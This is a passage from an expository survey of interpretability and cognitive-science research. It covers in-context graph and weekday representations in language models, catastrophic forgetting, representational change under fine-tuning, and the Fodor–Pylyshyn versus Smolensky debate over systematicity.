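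Arditi suggests that the previous-token heads create the grid as a by-product. If each occurrence of a word absorbs part of the word before it, the average over many occurrences contains a little of every neighbour. In the ring of four, let a, m, r and s be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so that every pair of words has a squared distance of 2. Adding the mean of its two neighbours to each word gives

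apple = a + (m + s)/2, milk = m + (a + r)/2, rock = r + (m + s)/2, sun = s + (a + r)/2.

The squared distance between "apple" and "milk" is now 1, while the squared distance between "apple" and "rock" is still 2. These distances match those of a square with the words at its corners in ring order. Arditi applied the same step to 16 random vectors and recovered the grid. Plate's warning to Elman about averages applies here too. But Arditi's explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid becomes clear only late in it.

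Two experiments suggest that the geometry also affects the model's answers. Park and colleagues moved the latest word's vector along the first two components to the average position of another word. In the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent without the move. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three dimensions that held most of the grid. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random dimensions made no difference. Switching off the 32 strongest copying heads instead reduced the probability to 28 per cent. Switching off those heads and removing the grid dimensions reduced it to 20 per cent, close to the chance level of 18.8.

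The geometry therefore affects what the model does. But these interventions don't show that the model reads positions from a map, since the same dimensions also help distinguish the words, and a copying circuit has to identify the current word before it can look up what followed it.

### Forming a geometry and using it

A map should help with questions that copying can't answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, all open and with 4 to 27 billion weights, on grids and on lines of 16 or 25 words.

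One experiment varied only where the walk appeared. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour when the walk was in their own unfinished reply, where the next word followed immediately. They struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The vectors fitted the graph about equally well in both cases, so in the second case the models must have formed the geometry but failed to use it.

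In another experiment, the prompt gave a few examples of a rule after the walk. On a grid, for instance, each example could pair a word with the word two steps below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 per cent right with a one-step or a two-step rule. For the one-step rule, picking an observed neighbour at random would give 33 per cent. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75 per cent right, so those models could learn the rule. The words' vectors also fitted the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the geometry did not carry over to the new task.

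Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, all of which can write out intermediate steps before answering. Some of them did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The failure may partly depend on how the prompt presents the task. Lepori and colleagues showed the whole task three times in one prompt, which did not help. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also repeats the whole task, with walks of 48 to 80 words, but reports that such demonstrations get models to use the representations. It leaves out questions whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the queried word in the walk, so that a model can't succeed by copying a word from one of those positions.

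The geometry a context produces also varies with the kind of task. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the path of vectors from word to word in a 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, as Elman had done in his network, and measured the angle between successive steps. For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees, and one through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.5) turns by 27 degrees. In walks on a six-by-six grid, a longer context made the paths straighter in the middle layers, and the model gave valid neighbours higher scores.

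Across five context lengths, the correlation between straightness and those scores was 0.99. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any two quantities that rise steadily with context length will correlate strongly. When the prompt gave a few example questions and answers, the paths became straighter where it repeated a template, but straightness did not correlate with whether the model solved the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, which would fit the difference between walks and rules.

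### A stated rule in place of examples

In a July 2026 preprint, David and Fomin of the security company Zenity gave models a rule instead of a random walk. They told the models that the calendar had been redefined, listed the seven days in a scrambled order, and added that the last day leads back to the first. They then asked, for example, which day is two steps after Monday.

They took the vector of the last token before the answer, three-quarters of the way through the layers. For each day, they averaged this vector over many questions and subtracted the mean of all seven days. They then used RSA to compare the distances between days with the number of steps between them around each ring, which is

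min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

for days in positions i and j. The scores are averages over ten scrambled orders:

| Model | Similarity to imposed order | Similarity to natural order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 |

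The largest models followed the imposed order closely. Among the smaller ones, Qwen-9B kept the old order and Qwen-4B showed a weak trace of both. Even the smallest Gemma, however, clearly favoured the imposed order. Llama-3.1-8B formed almost no imposed ring, with a score of 0.08.

When the prompt stated the ordinary week instead, the scores in Gemma-31B reversed, to −0.10 for a scrambled order and +0.87 for the natural one. The relations among the same words therefore change between contexts within one model, a possibility that Hu and colleagues' study of displacements had left open.

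The effect also appeared when the prompt only mentioned a day in passing, with the imposed order ahead of the natural one by 0.52 in Gemma-31B and 0.41 in Qwen-27B. This helps answer the possible objection that questions about order could themselves produce the ring, since the vector just before an answer partly reflects that answer.

The rule can also determine the shape of the arrangement. When the prompt arranged the days in a tree where each parent has two children, the ring disappeared and the days were grouped by depth. The match with depth was +0.67 in Gemma-31B and +0.68 in Qwen-27B. However, the vectors do not place connected items close together. In trees built from ordinary nouns, parents and children were the furthest apart, so the Dirichlet energy would be high even though the vectors reflect the hierarchy.

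### What patching a weekday shows

David and Fomin used activation patching to test whether the model uses the new order. Suppose the question is which day follows Monday, and the experimenter replaces Monday's activation with Tuesday's. The answer should change to Friday if the prompt defines Friday as the day after Tuesday, and to Wednesday under the ordinary calendar. Gemma-31B gave the answer expected from the patched-in day in every case under both calendars, across 42 pairs of days and two scrambled orders. Patching in a random vector of the same length changed the answer only at chance level.

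The smaller models were less consistent. In Gemma-E2B, patching worked 90 per cent of the time under the imposed order but never under the natural one. In Qwen-4B, it worked 73 per cent of the time under the imposed order and 100 per cent under the natural one.

David and Fomin infer that the model computes the answer from a map set by the context, because a fixed table would give the same answer under both calendars. This rules out a fixed table, but the model could instead look up the answer in the prompt by recognising the patched-in day as Tuesday, finding "Tuesday" in the stated list and copying the day after it. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the day's identity and the stated order, but David and Fomin acknowledge that it does not identify which direction in the vectors carries the effect. It therefore can't show that the model uses the ring.

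Questions about several steps give some support to the copying explanation. Gemma-31B always answered correctly for one step under the imposed order, but it got only 57 per cent right over one to six steps when it had to answer immediately. Under the ordinary calendar, its accuracy stayed near the maximum at every distance. When it worked through the imposed order one day at a time, it got everything right. A model with a usable map of the ring should be able to make longer jumps without going through every day in between, so this looks like a milder version of the gap that Lepori and colleagues found.

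### Why the weekday results differ

Park and colleagues found the old ring still dominant, whereas David and Fomin found almost no trace of it. Where they measured probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues averaged vectors at the names of the days. When David and Fomin followed Gemma-31B from the day's name to the end of the question, the vectors at the name still had the natural order, even though the model had already read the rule. The imposed order took over only towards the end. So even a large model given an explicit rule produces a result like Park's when measured at the day's name.

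Model size also matters, but it isn't the only factor, since small Gemma models did better than larger Qwen and Llama models. In David and Fomin's tests, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in Park's main experiments, also did not form a usable ring.

Neither study compared examples with a stated rule in the same model, so it is harder to judge how their effects differ. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma-31B the random pairs of days from Park's experiment and measuring the vectors both at the days' names and at the end of a question. If the usual order of the days still dominated the vectors at the end of the question, examples would be weaker than rules. The comparison should use the same measure throughout, because the first two principal components show only the largest differences, while David and Fomin's RSA used all the dimensions.

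### Two graphs in one prompt

If an old and a new ring can be present together, two new structures might be as well. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring, in segments of 100 words. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the two walks were equally common, PCA showed both graphs at once, in perpendicular dimensions.

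Simple mixing can place two graphs in separate dimensions, although Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying alone would produce a single blend instead of two separable structures. For example, seven unrelated words can be arranged in a circle, with one graph connecting each word to those one place away and another connecting it to those two places away. If each word's average contains its own vector plus half the mean of its neighbours in each graph, the first two principal components show the first ring and account for 61 per cent of the variance. The next two show the second ring and account for 31 per cent. The study's measure of fit is also puzzling, because the normalised energy in a ring prompt rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, when a better fit should lower it.

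They also patched the final vector from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word, and vice versa. In late layers, this transferred the preference for one graph's neighbours almost completely. The patched model even favoured connections that had never occurred in the receiving prompt, which they take as evidence that it was not replaying observed pairs. However, those connections could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the vector, and copying heads may already have written their prediction into the vector by the late layers. A stricter test would leave a connection out of both prompts.

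The steering experiment is more informative about each graph as a whole. Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors to new ring prompts recovered 45 per cent of the preference for the grid, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. Part of the vector, common to many words, therefore indicates which graph applies, much like a context cue. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together. This is plausible, but their results are better evidence that the signal affects the preference than that it comes from a map of the graph.

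### Replaced or only overruled

In the weekday experiments, the prompt may replace the stored concept, so that from some layer onwards the vectors no longer reflect the old order. Alternatively, the old order may remain in the vectors while a temporary structure determines the answer. Because the prompt doesn't change the weights, a fresh prompt would bring back the ordinary week in either case, so testing for that return can't show which is happening. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new arrangement from scratch or reshapes the stored one.

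The evidence so far suggests that the old order survives, at least at the names of the days. The old ring remained there in Park's experiment after the answers had changed, and in Gemma-31B after the prompt gave an explicit rule. At the end of the prompt, the score of −0.03 looks more as if the old order was replaced, but RSA could miss an order that persists in dimensions with little variance. The old order could persist without affecting the answers, like the irrelevant signals in the monkeys that Mante and colleagues studied.

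A probe trained to find the old order could succeed even if the model doesn't represent that order, because a flexible probe can learn each day's place in the ordinary week from any vector that still identifies the day. An intervention would be more informative. The prompt could redefine the week, name a day, and only then state whether the question is about the new order or the ordinary one. Later words can't affect the vector at the day's name, so it would be identical in both versions. Researchers could then remove the dimensions that hold the old ring in one run and those that hold the new ring in another, each time from the day's name onwards.

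If the model represents and uses both orders, removing the old ring should harm answers about the ordinary week but not the new order, and removing the new ring should do the opposite. If the prompt has replaced the old order, there should be no old ring to remove, and the model could answer questions about the ordinary week only by retrieving that order from its weights again. If removing the new ring doesn't affect answers about the new order, that ring is probably a by-product of copying.

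The days also differ along these dimensions, so the experimenters would have to check that the model can still distinguish them after each removal. They would also have to measure the effect at later words, where the model might rebuild what they removed. *Spokes, not a Ring* has a suitable setup for ordinary sentences. It changes the vector at the weekday's name in the second layer and measures the result at the full stop.

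## What further training does to learned concepts

A prompt that redefines the week has no lasting effect on a model, but further training changes the weights and may permanently erase some of what the model learned earlier. In *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) examined how much a network trained on facts about birds and fish forgets when it learns about a bird that swims and cannot fly.

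### The penguin

Rumelhart's network of plants and animals was trained for 500 sweeps before a penguin was added. One simulation repeatedly presented only "penguin can", with the correct answers "grow", "move" and "swim". Another mixed the penguin in with all the old facts, using the same step size. The network's error on the 15 old questions with the relation "can" was measured throughout both simulations.

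Training on penguins alone taught the network the new facts much faster. But the network also began treating all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. This mainly damaged outputs where the old answer differs from the penguin's, so the answers for birds became much worse. The answers for fish improved slightly, because a fish can do exactly what a penguin can.

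With mixed training, the network learned less from each exposure to the penguin. It eventually learned the right answers, and its old answers never became more than slightly less accurate. McClelland and his co-authors use this contrast to explain why the brain has two memory systems. They propose that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and reinstates them over time in the neocortex, which can then learn them gradually among older material.

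### One weight change and two birds

The damage comes from the same shared weights that allow the network to generalise. Suppose the output unit for "fly" adds up the activity of the hidden units, each multiplied by a weight. A training step on a new item changes each weight by −ε(y − d)h, where y is the item's output, d is the correct value and h is the hidden unit's activity. The same step changes the output for an old item by

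Δy_old = −ε (y − d) (h_old · h_new).

The last factor is the dot product of the two hidden vectors. It is zero if the items share no active units, and large if their vectors are similar.

In a simple example network, the robin, the canary and the penguin each activate one hidden unit that all birds share and one unit of their own, all at a level of 1. The weight from the shared unit to the output "fly" starts at 1, and the weights from the birds' own units start at 0. The output is therefore 1 for the penguin too, because the network generalises from the other birds. The correct value is 0, so a training step of size 0.25 lowers both of the penguin's weights by 0.25. The penguin's output falls to 0.5, but the robin's also falls, to 0.75, because it depends on the shared unit's weight.

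| Training | Robin | Canary | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penguin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step on the penguin | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Penguin alone, until correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Penguin and robin, until both are correct | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All three, until all are correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Continued training on the robin fully protects what the network has learned about the robin, but only partly protects what it has learned about the canary. Mixed training therefore has to include a wide range of old items, or at least items similar to those at risk of being forgotten.

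The same dot product is helpful when a new fact also holds for the old items. In later simulations, McClelland found that a network of this kind can learn new information quickly and without interference when the information is consistent with what the network has already learned. The penguin caused interference because the network represented it as similar to a bird, but the correct answers for it were those of a fish.

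The forgetting in the penguin simulation probably came mostly from changes to the later weights, which turn an item's vector in the item layer into an answer. If the penguin had its own input unit, as the other items did, training on penguins alone would not have changed the robin's input weights. The robin's vector would therefore have stayed the same, apart from the effect of any trainable offsets that all items share.

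### Losing a whole list

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They borrowed a memory experiment in which people learn a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, people still recalled more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it produced a single correct answer on the second.

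The network had a context cue that indicated which list applied. But the pairs in both lists began with the same words, so the hidden vectors probably overlapped a great deal even though the correct answers differed. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that McCloskey and Cohen also found that a network forgot sums it had learned earlier, and that Roger Ratcliff found similar forgetting in several other networks.

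One way to reduce forgetting is to make the hidden vectors overlap less. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, describes a method by Robert French that pushes the vectors of successive items apart while keeping each one close to a prototype. The method significantly reduced forgetting. However, McClelland and his co-authors point out that reducing overlap also reduces how much a network can carry over from one item to another.

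The workshop summary also describes measuring forgetting by savings, meaning how much less training the network needs to relearn the old material than it needed to learn it at first. A network that gets every old answer wrong may still relearn the material quickly, so wrong answers alone don't show that the old concepts are gone.

### Destroyed, misread or rotated

Further training can affect a learned geometry in at least three ways. It can destroy the geometry, for example by moving the robin and the salmon to the same point. It can leave the geometry intact but change the readout, the later weights that turn the geometry into answers. Or it can rotate the whole space, which changes every vector but keeps all the distances between them the same.

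Suppose the robin is at (1, 0) and the salmon at (0, 1), and the readout for "fly" is the first coordinate. A quarter turn moves the robin to (0, 1) and the salmon to (−1, 0). They are still 1.41 apart, but the old readout now gives 0 for the robin and −1 for the salmon. A new readout that uses the second coordinate gives the right answers again. Four measurements together can tell the outcomes apart:

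| Outcome | Each item's vector before and after | RSA or CKA | Old readout | Newly trained readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry destroyed | different | low | fails | fails |
| Readout changed | same | high | works | works |
| Space rotated | different | high | fails | works |

Besides these pure cases, further training can greatly change the distances between items without merging any of them. A new readout may then work even though CKA is low.

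Conversely, CKA can stay high when a layer loses a distinction. If a layer represents just two unrelated features and loses the weaker one completely, linear CKA falls only to 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the weaker feature's variance divided by the stronger one's. In the network of Lampinen and colleagues, the hard feature had about a tenth of the easy feature's variance. Losing it would reduce CKA to about 0.995, even though the network could no longer do half of its task.

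Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, apply a similar distinction to single features, which they treat as directions φ in a layer. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)².

Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If they rotate to 45 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 0.67, and a readout for one picks up some of the other. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't recover lost capacity, but that realigning the readout can repair a mismatch if the features keep their full capacity.

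They tested this on a vision transformer, an image-recognition network that uses attention. It learned five pairs of image classes one after another, and its accuracy on earlier pairs fell. A readout that followed the features to their new directions restored accuracy on the first pair but helped only marginally with the others. They conclude that the features had mainly faded, meaning their vectors had become shorter. This conclusion is tentative because they estimated the features with a separate network, and because a readout with larger weights could compensate for shorter vectors if the features don't overlap.

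### The same language model before and after

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. Some start with mid-training, which is more text prediction on selected material such as mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has it produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Because the model has the same layers before and after this training, researchers can give both versions the same texts and compare them layer by layer.

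Three studies have done this with CKA or a close relative. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published models before and after supervised fine-tuning. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) mid-trained models on about 27 billion tokens and then applied RL. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained copies of one small model with either supervised fine-tuning or RL, and compared copies that performed about equally well on the new task.

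| Model | Further training | Similarity to the model before that training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-32B | supervised fine-tuning | above 0.98 up to layer 56, about 0.94 in the last layer | Zhao and colleagues |
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | mid-training | last layer: about 0.63 on maths, 0.89 on Wikipedia | Runwal and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | mid-training | about 0.41 on maths in layer 48 | Runwal and colleagues |
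| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | mid-training | about 0.71 on web text in layer 29 | Runwal and colleagues |
| The same three 8B models | RL after mid-training | at least 0.9993 in every layer | Runwal and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | supervised fine-tuning | 0.56 (nearest neighbours only) | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RL | 0.94 (nearest neighbours only) | Shenfeld and colleagues |

The scores for OLMo2 and Qwen after supervised fine-tuning aren't comparable, though they seem to show that it changes OLMo2's representations much less. Shenfeld and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both models, so the score can't be high merely because the broad groups stay in place. The models and the training data also differ.

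In OLMo2, the average vector also moved by more than 12 units in the last layers, but by less than 1 in most earlier layers. CKA does not detect this shift because it subtracts the average first. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a 2026 study of robot-control models, likewise found that a different kind of fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the layers and left the rest intact. However, it measured change using the cosine between average activations, which can stay high even when the individual vectors are rearranged.

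LLaMA-3.1 solved 43.1 per cent of a set of maths problems after mid-training and 64.6 per cent after RL, yet its CKA between those two stages never fell below 0.9996. Runwal and colleagues averaged each text's vectors into one before comparing, which could hide changes at individual words. And by the formula for two features, a model could completely lose a feature with nearly 4 per cent of the dominant one's variance and still have a CKA of 0.9993. The scores show that the broad geometry survived, but not that every concept did.

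Runwal and colleagues also report that mid-training changed over 90 per cent of the weights by at least 1 per cent, while RL changed only about 5 per cent by that much. Shenfeld and colleagues urge caution about such counts. In their own experiments, RL seemed to leave many weights untouched only because the number format rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the model performed identically, but its updates were no longer sparse.

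### Does a changed geometry mean forgetting?

*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with the original. The versions whose geometry had changed most tended to predict unfamiliar text worse, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variance in ranks.

The layers that fine-tuning changes most are not necessarily the ones a task depends on. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They used an approximation to activation patching to find the components each task depends on, and checked the result with actual patching. The locations of these components were largely unrelated to where the representations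 had changed most. Fine-tuning on one task could also worsen performance on another when both relied heavily on the same components.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a better predictor in the model's outputs. For each question in the new task, they compared the probabilities p that the original model gave to possible answers with the probabilities q after training, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

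KL = Σ p log(p/q), taken over all possible answers.

Suppose the original model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one 0.1. Training that changes these to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 produces a divergence of 0.14 from the original model. Training that shifts most of the probability to the second correct answer, giving 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, produces a divergence of 2.33, although both trained models are right 99 per cent of the time. RL tends towards the smaller change because it rewards answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever answer the examples contain.

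In a small network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variance in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing. Changes in activations explained 52 to 55 per cent. In the language models, the divergence explained 71 per cent.

How much the network forgot depended on how far the feedback pushed it from its earlier answers, not on the use of RL as such. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network example answers chosen to be correct and as close as possible to its original outputs, it forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with RL. They don't know why a larger shift on the new task does more damage to old ones, and they tested only moderately sized models.

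### What keeps an old distinction in place

A learned concept has no built-in tendency to persist. It is reliably stable through further training only if the feedback continues to reward the old distinction or something protects the weights that carry it. Mixed training continues to reward the old distinction, because any drift in the network's answers about the robin produces an error that training then corrects.

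Without either, a concept may survive only because the new task happens not to disturb it. Masip and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that errors on the new task don't change features that are never active in it, though weight decay can still make those features fade. Features are most at risk when the new task activates them but gives them a conflicting role, as the penguin did with the features of birds.

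A common way to protect weights is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the new task's error:

E = E_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i*)².

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the old training, F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no old examples during the new training, but it relies on F_i to identify which weights to protect. In the digit experiment, a measure of weight change that used such estimates explained only 58 per cent of the variance in forgetting.

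Protecting old concepts also limits how much new facts can improve them. In the example with three birds, if the shared weight were frozen at 1, the penguin's own weight could fall to −1, which would correct the penguin's output without changing the robin's or the canary's. But a new bird that activates only the shared unit would still get an output of 1 for "fly". After mixed training on all three birds, it would get 0.75, because training would have lowered the shared weight, which applies to all birds.

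## Smolensky's cup of coffee and the demand for stable constituents

In the language networks described so far, a word such as "boy" produces a somewhat different vector in each sentence. In the late 1980s, this kind of variation was central to a dispute over whether networks can explain thinking at all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that they cannot, except as the hardware for a different kind of system. They defended the view, which they call Classical, that thinking consists of operations on symbols with a sentence-like structure. Their opponents, the connectionists, included Hinton, Rumelhart and Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado.

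### John loves the girl

Any native speaker of English who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call abilities systematic when they are intrinsically connected in this way. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could lack this connection, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary is like a phrase book in this respect, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

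Their argument applies this to thought:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, or constituents, in a different arrangement.
3. Each part must mean the same in both thoughts. Otherwise they would not concern the same people and the same relation.
4. Nothing about the design of a network requires its states to share parts.
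5. The mind is therefore not a network at the level of thought, although a network might implement the symbol system that does the thinking.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that someone could wire a network to have two related thoughts, but they object that someone could just as easily wire it to have only one. If one unit stands for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q", the network might infer P from the first but not from the second. They say that people do not have such gaps.

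They offer no experiments for the first step, which they think nobody could plausibly deny. They also extend it to animals, and are "prepared to bet" that an animal able to pick out a square larger than a triangle can learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square. Some critics denied that thought is systematic, and others said they did not understand the claim. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) defends the claim against both. It is hard to doubt for simple thoughts like those about John and the girl, but it is less clear how far it extends.

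The argument also applies to the separate patterns that Hinton used for the same person in different roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that if "John as agent" and "John as patient" are unrelated features, each is no more related to the other than to "has a handle", and a mind might have one without the other.

In the third step, Fodor and Pylyshyn require a word to make only "approximately the same" contribution to each sentence, and they think people overestimate how much meanings vary. They say "chicken" has two meanings, the animal in "feed the chicken" and the food in "chicken to eat". They argue that if the words "feed the" could create the animal meaning, "feed the veal" would make sense too. They think "good" always means "answers to the relevant interest", and that it seems to mean different things in "good book" and "good rest" only because the interest changes.

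### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Smolensky accepts that thoughts have constituents but denies that a constituent has to be the same in every context. He also thinks the argument applies only to networks with one unit per concept. In a distributed representation, part of a pattern can stand for part of a thought.

Smolensky's example came from Pylyshyn, who suggested in a 1984 debate that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". Smolensky asks why one should start with a cup, since coffee also comes in cans and grows on trees. The table shows the subtraction for all three, with 1 marking a feature that is present. The features for the cup are adapted from Smolensky's, and the others are added for illustration.

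| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee (cup) | Coffee (can) | Coffee (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small rounded pieces | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
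| Hanging from a branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the empty cup removes the handle, as it should, but leaves "brown liquid touching porcelain", which belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. Smolensky concludes that one can divide the whole into coffee and cup only approximately, and that the remainder represents coffee in the context of a cup. In a symbol system, a symbol's context is the other symbols around it, but in his networks the context also changes the pattern that represents the coffee.

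Smolensky describes the different coffee patterns as having a family resemblance. In the table, coffee in a cup and coffee in a can share one feature of three, which gives a cosine of 0.33. So do coffee in a can and coffee on a tree. But coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree share no features. Smolensky expects real patterns to overlap much more than this, and says that the overlap causes them to have similar effects.

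Researchers find attribute directions in language models by much the same subtraction, but they average over many word pairs, which removes the variation Smolensky wanted to point out.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had seen a version of this reply before they published, and they call it little more than hand-waving. The inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid because "slower than" is the same relation throughout. If it means something merely similar in each premise, they see no reason why the conclusion should follow. Nor is it enough for each of the similar relations to be transitive. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, but nothing follows about how turtles compare with Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

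This is a good objection to relying on family resemblance alone, because a chain of similar patterns can connect two that share nothing, like coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree. Something must stay constant, but it can be one component of a pattern whose other components vary. Suppose the pattern for "slower than" is (1, 0.3) in the sentence about turtles and (1, −0.2) in the sentence about rabbits. If the later layers use only the first number, the two patterns have the same effect on the inference.

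### Parts that are not there as copies

Smolensky also proposed a general way to build such patterns. The method, which Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, calls the tensor product representation, gives one vector to each filler, such as John, and one to each role, such as the person who loves. It multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, and adds up the results for all the filler–role pairs:

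thought = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i.

Let John be (6, 1) and the girl (1, 4). Let the role of the one who loves be (1, 1), and the role of the one who is loved (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, we get:

| | Pattern over four units |
|---|---|
| John as the one who loves | (6, 6, 1, 1) |
| The girl as the one who is loved | (1, −1, 4, −4) |
| John loves the girl (the sum of the two) | (7, 5, 5, −3) |
| The girl loves John | (7, −5, 5, 3) |

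Neither number in John's vector appears in the pattern for "John loves the girl", but the vector is easy to recover. Half the sum of the first two numbers in the pattern is 6, and half the sum of the last two is 1, which gives John's vector, (6, 1). Using differences instead of sums gives the girl's vector, (1, 4). The scheme also avoids the problem with separate features for each role, because John's patterns in the two roles are both products of the same vector.

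Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this is not enough. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), they require a Classical constituent to be present whenever the whole is, just as the word "John" is on the page whenever "John loves the girl" is. In the tensor product, the vector for John exists only after someone extracts it. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that such a part cannot cause anything, so mental processes cannot be sensitive to it. They accuse Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure. Smolensky later said he had solved the problem in principle, with vectors that encode Classical trees. Fodor remained unconvinced in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

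The philosopher Tim van Gelder rejects the demand that a whole contain copies of its parts. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), he distinguishes two ways to build a whole out of parts, which he developed further in 1990. A concatenative scheme, like written English, keeps a copy of each part in the whole. A functionally compositional scheme needs only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back.

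He illustrates this with Gödel numbers, which encode logical formulas as integers. If the sign for "not" is assigned 3 and P is assigned 5, the formula "not P" is encoded as 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by factoring 1944 into primes, but neither digit appears in the numeral. Jordan Pollack's networks similarly compressed a sequence into one pattern of hidden activity, from which they could reliably recover the elements in order.

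Recovering the parts does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin, who want processes to respond to structure while the parts are still combined. The small tensor example shows that this is possible. Reversing the signs of the second and fourth numbers turns the vector for "John loves the girl", (7, 5, 5, −3), into the vector for "the girl loves John", (7, −5, 5, 3). The same operation works for any two fillers, without extracting either of them. David Chalmers reported a trained network that did something similar, converting the compressed patterns of active sentences directly into those of passive ones.

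So the claim that parts must be present as copies to have effects is too strong. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for it, beyond asking how else processes could be sensitive to structure. But van Gelder himself admitted in 1989 that connectionists had scarcely begun to devise processes that respond to structure without such copies. He thought the best Classical argument was that these processes would prove infeasible for the full complexity of human thought. The vectors in the example are also chosen by hand, so it shows that a network could be systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied, but not that training tends to make networks systematic.

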